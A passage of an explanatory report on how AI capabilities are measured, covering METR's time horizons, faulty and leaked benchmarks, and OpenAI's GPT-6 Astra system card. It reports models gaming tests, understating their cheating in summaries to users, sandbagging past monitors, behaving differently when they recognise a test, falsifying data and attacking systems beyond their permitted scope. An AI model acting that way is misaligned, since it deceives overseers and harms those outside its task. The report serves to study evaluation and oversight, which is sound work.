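That doubling time is about 110 days, down from about seven months in METR's original chart of March 2025. Most of the change had already appeared in METR's estimates from version 1.1 of the suite, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure falls between the two, so it confirms the faster pace of recent years but does not show that the pace has increased again.

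Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

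METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If the bar is lower than the standard METR's staff would require to use a design, these ratings are consistent with the verdict that no design was useful. Faisal is harsher, saying that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work.

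A trend is much harder to draw from ratings like these than from task lengths. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can be ranked, but the gaps between them aren't measured, so they can't be used to calculate anything like a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more research.

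Part of the difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from training. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well when a program can check the result at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to confirm. Models therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to turn into tests.

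### What a harder test costs

One reason tests take so long to build is that they require skilled people's time. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR, explains that building tasks and timing people on them were both so expensive that the team did only as much as a sound result required.

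The cost of testing grows with the agents' ability. Suppose METR wanted three people to complete each of 20 tasks that take a working month, which it counts as 167 hours. That is about 10,000 hours of work, or roughly $1 million at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, not counting people who try and fail. Hiring more people would let METR time the tasks in parallel, but each attempt would still take at least a month to complete. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about a fifth in that month.

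Running the agents also costs money. AISI estimates that a week-long task can take billions of tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, six runs of 2 billion tokens each would cost $12,000 for one model on one task. A suite of 50 such tasks would cost $600,000 for each new model.

Then someone has to check that the test works, which takes more work than it sounds. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised another 53. If all the revised tasks came from the original 170, as seems likely, METR dropped or corrected 40% of them. Some descriptions had confused people, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks were easy to pass by cheating. Flaws were about as common in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections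 raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Errors are probably most common in the hardest problems, because fewer people can spot them.

Finally, a test has to stay secret, or models may learn the answers in training. METR keeps most of its tasks private and will run them only where the company hosting the model agrees to retain no data. For openly available models, it has to find a host that makes this promise and runs the model correctly. Because outsiders can't check the private tasks for mistakes, METR also has to find more of them itself.

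In cybersecurity, the main cost of a test can be obtaining software flaws that nobody has published. The most convincing test of whether an agent can find new flaws uses these. A tester has to discover or buy each one, and cannot reuse it with confidence once the details are public. At $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any agent had attempted it.

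### The pace of releases

Developers do not wait for testing to finish before they release new models. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At one to two weeks per evaluation, METR would need four to eight weeks to measure those four models one after another, and other developers also release models this often.

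METR responds to the pace of releases by leaving some models off its time-horizon chart. At one point in 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all from leading developers. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and says it prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about risk. Limited access slows testers further. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to a new model and soon reach its usage cap.

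Building a new test suite takes far longer than evaluating a new model on an existing one. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and revised the suite in early 2026. In May 2026 it warned that the revised suite could not measure the best models reliably, but it took more than six months to publish results from longer tasks. At the pace METR now reports, time horizons would more than triple in six months.

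By the same arithmetic, a harder suite adds little time. If its longest tasks are twice as long as the best agent's horizon, the agent reaches them in 3.6 months. If they are four times as long, it takes about seven months. For an agent that already succeeds at week-long tasks half the time, tasks that take a working month would provide roughly that fourfold margin and last until the summer of 2027. The estimates would become imprecise before then, because fitting the curve requires tasks longer than the horizon.

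Academic research is slower still. The Frontier Lag audit put the median paper 10.45 points behind the best available model. Gringras and Salahshoor began with 112,303 records from a database of academic publications, kept 18,574 that evaluate language models, and could measure the gap for 12,668 of these.

The audit measures that gap at the time of testing, so slow publication cannot fully explain it. Part of the gap comes from age, since researchers may have tested a model that a newer one had already overtaken. Another part, which the audit calls tier lag, comes from testing a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, is available. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers made these choices, though they mention lack of access as a possible reason.

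Readers of these papers may not notice the gap. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, and only 18.4% of the papers available in full state when the tests took place. In an invented example from the audit, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and doctors and regulators cite the result as if it applied to current products.

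### What critics say about the tasks and the people

Most criticism of the time horizon concerns what METR measures rather than how it calculates it. Lee objects that the tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people at work often have to deal with colleagues, change their goals halfway, and decide what needs doing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* supports this objection with METR's own data. The original study rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like difficult real work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. The article argues that this should have been the headline result, and that it would have attracted far less attention.

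METR accepts much of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and its later research found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR also says a two-hour horizon means work that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours without knowing the project. An experienced member of the team might need much less time. The original study's author adds that any task a program can mark can also be used to train models, so a program-graded test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating models' abilities at all.

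Horizons also vary between kinds of work. The same author reports that they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes when clicking through websites to book a venue. The ratio comes from 2025 models and may have changed since, but it is a good reason not to apply METR's headline figure to a browser agent.

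Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' internal records now show how misleading the charts are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Since the agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon is perhaps three hours. METR's new suite puts the best models' horizon at about a week, more than ten times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

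The comparison is strong evidence against reading "one week" as a statement about ordinary work. It is weaker evidence against METR's narrower claim, because OpenAI's staff assign tasks that depend on the company's own systems and on unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's figures also rose quickly. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23% in March.

The other criticism is that METR has limited data on how long the tasks take people. Most tasks it timed have only a few successful attempts, and the result depends on conventions that METR could reasonably have set differently. Timing top engineers, who would be faster than METR's contractors, would shorten the horizons. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the time estimates for tasks with several successful attempts by about 25%. METR also ignores the times of people who gave up, and counting those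 as evidence that a task is long would also lengthen the horizons.

METR replies that such errors hardly affect the trend. Its original tasks ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a consistent error of 25% makes little difference to how fast horizons double. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the past two years. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that most of the longest tasks have no human timings. Those tasks separate the newest models from one another, so if METR systematically misjudges their length, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

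Buyers might prefer a horizon at 99% reliability, since that is closer to what unattended work requires. The author considers this impossible to measure with a task suite of the present size. It would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR had to revise or remove many of its first 170 tasks, so that standard is far from being met.

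### Could AI write the tests, or could tests have no ceiling?

METR's November results are discouraging about using AI to write tests faster, since its researchers would not have used any of the evaluations that models designed. The improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar suggests that this could change within a year or two. But coming up with tasks is only part of the delay. Someone still has to check that each task is fair and scored correctly, and measure how long it takes a person. Timing a month-long task takes a person a month of work, even if AI wrote the task.

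AI is more promising for building tests whose correct answers are easy to recognise. A program could hide faults in thousands of large pieces of software for an agent to find, so every answer would be known in advance. Such tests would be cheap to make, hard to memorise and easy to replace. They would also be ideal training material, so they would extend the scale mainly for the kinds of task that agents already do best. Models can also help with the routine parts of testing. METR already uses them to flag suspicious runs for human review, and more help of this kind could shorten evaluations, which each take one to two weeks.

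Another remedy is to score how good each solution is instead of whether it passes. METR scores every run as a success or a failure, even on tasks that ask the agent to make something as fast or as accurate as possible. Opus 4.6 passed three of METR's machine-learning research tasks on every run, so METR could no longer use those tasks to tell whether a later model was better. Scoring quality might have kept them useful for comparing models for some time.

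Open-ended tasks also let researchers measure an agent's ability in money. Suppose an agent and a group of engineers each get the same budget to speed up a large program. With $100, the agent wins easily because the engineers can barely get started. With $100,000, the engineers may still be finding improvements after the agent has stopped finding any. The budget at which the engineers catch up would measure the agent's ability, and it could keep rising as agents improved. METR's expenditure horizon is one of these open-ended measures, and it uses spending instead of task length.

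A measure like this postpones saturation, but comparing agents with people would still be expensive. To learn whether engineers overtake an agent at $1 million, someone has to spend $1 million on engineers or extrapolate from smaller budgets, much as METR now extrapolates beyond its longest tasks. The result would also depend on wages and token prices, so an agent's score could rise because tokens had become cheaper. That might help buyers, who care about price, but mixing price with capability makes it harder to track what models can do.

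Using records of real work removes the need to write test tasks. OpenAI's researchers give agents new tasks every day, and the tasks get harder as the staff learn to trust the agents with more. This makes it difficult to tell a change in the agents from a change in their work. OpenAI also has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Only the developer can see these records in full. As agents become too capable for the tests that outsiders can afford to build, more of the best evidence about them will probably come from such records.

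## How leaked answers, cheating and awareness of testing spoil results

Even a test that is hard enough can give a wrong score. Answers may have leaked into the model's training data, the scoring program may be faulty, the agent may cheat, or the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Leaked answers raise scores, but the other faults can raise or lower them, so a reader can't correct for these faults by subtracting a few points from every result.

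### Faulty scoring and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI agents write software. It has 500 problems, each from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

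OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

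Most of these faults make scores too low. In 49 problems the tests are too narrow and require details the bug report never mentions. One test requires a new function to have a particular name, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. In 26 the tests are too wide and check for things nobody asked for. One bug report describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 7 have various other faults.

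OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure honest improvement.

Leaked answers were raising scores at the same time. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a particular parameter that the bug report does not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from its memory of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, though the model may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

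OpenAI then looked for leaks in other companies' models. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark across 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact problem details for at least some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count of leaked problems, so readers cannot use the audit to correct published scores for leaks.

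The two faults also make each other worse. When the tests require a detail that the bug report omits, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that must work it out. A higher score may then reflect more exposure to the benchmark in training. OpenAI gives this as its main reason for abandoning the benchmark.

OpenAI competes with the other companies that report these scores, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But the research group Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and runs only the 484 problems that it has validated on its own systems.

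### Public and private tasks

The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so anyone can read one, run its tests and show when they reject a correct answer. But developers gather training data from the same open-source projects, so the answers can end up in that data too. This can happen without a company intending it, because the code, release notes and discussions of the benchmark are all over the internet.

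Even a list of topics can help a developer train for a test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's time-horizon tasks are easy to target because they are publicly known to concentrate on areas such as cybersecurity and machine learning. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The article doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose, since developers already have commercial reasons to train heavily in these areas. Unlike leaked answers, such training makes the model better at the kind of task it practised, but its score is misleading when applied to other kinds of work.

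Test makers can compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. OpenAI suggests putting tasks behind a password and marking them with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. The string only helps if developers do this filtering. OpenAI also recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it checked for leaks there, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

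### Cheating and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also cheat during the test itself. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In June 2026 it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In some runs, for example, the agent obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

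METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. This time it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if METR counts the cheating as failure (1 in 6), 50% if METR discards those runs (1 in 2), and 83% if METR counts the cheating as success (5 in 6). Because METR has so few tasks this long, such differences can change a strong model's time horizon a great deal.

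Each treatment makes a doubtful assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting those runs as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always could have. Discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are typical, although an agent may well cheat mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The figure of 270 hours is also doubtful because no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

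All three results also depend on how well METR detects cheating. A run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success, and a false alarm can cause an honest success to be scored as a failure. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so stricter instructions might have produced a different horizon. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

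METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but weaker than one based on a measurement. A trend cannot rule out a sudden jump, which tests are partly meant to detect, and the other scores came from the company that was about to sell the model. Later evidence supports METR's view. METR's November update put newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, so 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, was almost certainly much too high for Sol.

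Cheating had affected METR's results before, but by less. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's estimated horizon was 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. The estimates differed by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests that Sol cheated more because training had made it more persistent and better at following instructions. But the same document reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 15% for GPT-5.5 to 12% for Sol, so a model's cheating rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

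### Recognising a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

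The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The method has to be fitted to each model, because questions that reveal awareness of testing in one model can work little better than chance in another.

These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it thinks about being tested while working on a task. Testers estimate how often that happens by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The table gives results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of the results come from AISI and some from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage.

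| Tester and test | Model | Runs in which the model voiced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, before the release of GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 (one version) | 43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Apollo, before the release of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, extra high effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| AISI, chances to sabotage safety research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% |
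| AISI, sabotage already under way | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Only figures from the same test are comparable. Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 are 43% on one test and 27.7% on another, so a reader who compared Sol's 16% with Astra's 41.1% could mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models.

A low rate is also ambiguous, because Sol may have recognised fewer of Apollo's tests than GPT-5.5 did, or recognised just as many and written about it less often. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities in its system card. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the uncertainty as especially worrying in a model that also cheats a lot.

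### Acting on that recognition

Recognising a test spoils the result only if it changes what the model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the evaluation differential as the difference in a given behaviour between a task the model recognises as a test and the same task made to look like ordinary use. Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files in 98% of recognised tests but in only 90% of ordinary tasks. The differential is 8 percentage points, and the test makes the agent look safer than it is. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same way in ordinary use has a differential of zero.

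Researchers disagree about how large the effect usually is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test and acting on that recognition as abilities that vary independently. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety tests. These findings are compatible if what a model writes about being tested is a poor guide to the internal signals that affect its behaviour.

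A model may also misjudge what a test is for. When Sol seemed to recognise one of Apollo's tests, it often got the purpose wrong, and in one assessment it was completely wrong in about 70% of runs. A model that makes this mistake could change its behaviour without improving its score.

OpenAI tested whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better conduct. It replayed the start of each of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, then let each model continue in a simulated computer. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had said it might be in a test, the drop was about 57%. These remarks therefore don't account for the improvement, although awareness that the models didn't voice still might.

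Awareness of testing can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against systems outside the exercise. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in practice. AISI does not yet know whether this is the case, and warns against assuming it, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

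Testers have started to withhold conclusions for this reason. In 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had voiced awareness of being tested in all three kinds of scenario, according to the system card as quoted by Willison (2025). Apollo did publish its results for Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model voiced awareness so often and there was so little time for testing.

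### Deliberate underperformance

Most of these results concern what a model tends to do. In tests of capability, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores low. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) reported that GPT-5 would sometimes underperform to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Testers often look for sandbagging by giving a model the same questions with and without a reason to fail. Apollo did this with Sol and found no drop in accuracy when the model had an incentive to answer incorrectly. That is reassuring about that incentive, but because the method only compares the two conditions, it would miss a model that underperformed in both.

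When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, it could evade monitors designed to detect this. The result is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to. But it makes failure on a dangerous task weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, since the model could have failed on purpose undetected.

### How well the remedies work

Private tasks are the best protection against leaks, but they do little about the other faults. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and Sol still cheated on them. OpenAI favours benchmarks such as GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result. Human reviewers cost far more than a scoring program, but they can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, which would have helped with the 49 problems whose tests were too narrow.

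Reading transcripts is the main defence against cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR did this for OpenAI's o3. On tasks with an open-ended score, METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high results. It then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and discovered many more attempts, because most attempts had not produced a high score. On tasks that an agent either passes or fails, METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, which people had to spend time sorting out.

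Testers detect cheating best when they can see the model's reasoning as well as its actions. AISI found that Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, but described the same conduct as cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only the actions were much less reliable. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If this trend continues, testers will find it harder to detect cheating, sandbagging and awareness of testing, since they rely on the reasoning to detect all three.

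Repairing the scoring corrects errors in both directions, but one round of repairs is rarely enough. SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired benchmark, with three experts independently reviewing each of 1,699 problems to choose its 500, yet at least 82 of those 500 were still faulty. Faults matter more as models improve, because a strong model solves most of the sound problems and the faulty ones make up a growing share of its failures. The best model scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems, only slightly more than the number OpenAI found faulty.

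Clearer rules can reduce cheating and other misconduct with little effort. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra's out-of-bounds attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Testers still have to decide which version's results to report. Explicit instructions are fairer to the model and measure its skill more cleanly, but vaguer ones may be closer to everyday use, where people seldom list everything an agent must not do.

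Realistic settings are the most promising answer to evaluation awareness, and OpenAI's replays of real work are the most developed example, though still imperfect. When a model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replays also cover only the kinds of work that people already give an agent, so they are less useful for testing rare or dangerous tasks.

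## What developers test and what they publish

Replays of everyday work miss rare and dangerous tasks, so developers test for those separately before release and then choose which results to publish. Their main publication is the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. Leading developers publish long cards, such as the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Most companies that sell agents publish nothing comparable about the agent itself.

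### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it began to release the model. The testing it describes has five main parts:

1. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass tests of whether it respects limits on its actions. A period of restricted use followed.
2. OpenAI ran automated benchmarks of dangerous skills, factual errors, and responses to harmful requests.
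3. Experts inside and outside the company looked for weaknesses that fixed tests miss. Four private firms, for example, searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
4. OpenAI compared the model's dangerous abilities with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.
5. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

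The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to create biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level, and a higher level requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI research. Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge as evidence, with thresholds based on how well human experts do:

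| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, so the raw scores may understate its abilities. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives a cautious upper estimate. Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the 60-question test of practical know-how depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores imply that it answered 38 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to be able to answer 10 of those 16 correctly.

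By the cautious count, Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High. The thresholds for the Critical level are less well supported. In the tests for that level, a model must predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three of the four are new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and Astra did not reach any of them.

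The cybersecurity tests show the limits of benchmarks more clearly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which agents turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that leaked answers inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

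OpenAI's experts then told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of the browser that lacked some of the official release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the release itself. It also gained elevated privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

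In its own tests, the security firm Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's findings and those of OpenAI's experts can both be right, because the targets and setups differed. OpenAI's experts ran Astra in the Codex harness at its "ultra" effort setting, with up to 64 agents working under it.

### What the card covers, and in which setup

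Astra's card also covers health advice, factual errors, protections for users under 18, and whether the model oversteps its instructions. Its main text contains little about how well Astra does ordinary jobs. Those results are in the launch announcement, including 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Neither document gives a consistency score for everyday tasks like the one Rabanser and colleagues calculated.

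According to the announcement's end note, the scores are the highest that each model reached at any effort setting. OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT may give slightly different results.

OpenAI ran many of the card's safety tests without the finished product's safeguards. This is a sensible way to learn what the model would do if those safeguards failed, but customers use the model with them in place. Ordinary users and security specialists also get different versions. When asked to write a sample attack that proves a software flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

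Instructions make a similar difference. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions to see whether they would accidentally cause harm. It tested them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user before acting. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI's own users get this policy by default. A company that builds an agent on one of these models without a similar policy would probably see rates closer to the higher figures.

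Such a company may also get weaker protection from OpenAI's misconduct monitor, which checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The monitor does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers. In the other, it cannot automatically pause requests that do not include a record of the earlier conversation.

The behavior of Anthropic's models also depends on the setup. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where standing instructions include safety rules, than through the API without such instructions.

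Reported failure rates also depend on how testers count failures. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, estimated that attackers would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios if they had 15 tries at each. The extra tries explain part of the difference, since at OpenAI's failure rate, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

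A single company's documents can give different figures for the same behaviour. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a decoy system that they were not supposed to attack. The launch announcement gives the rate at which Sol attacked the decoy as 48%. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort, and an appendix to the card gives 59.6% on a slightly revised test.

OpenAI listed six updates in the card's first four weeks. One corrected Astra's scores on a set of medical benchmarks, which OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. On one of these benchmarks, the launch announcement gives 63.4% and the corrected card gives 64.7%. The last update added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI introduced dots after it had released the model and published the original card.

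### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Detailed cards are rare for agents. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information about each of 30 products. They used what was public on 31 December 2025 and corrections from the companies, and did not test any of the agents. Seven researchers filled in the fields, and at least one other person checked each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

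| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The agent has its own system card | 4 |
| The developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| The developer reports capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| People can report security flaws through a formal programme | 18 |

The four products with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the paper mentions only two, but its main findings name all four.)

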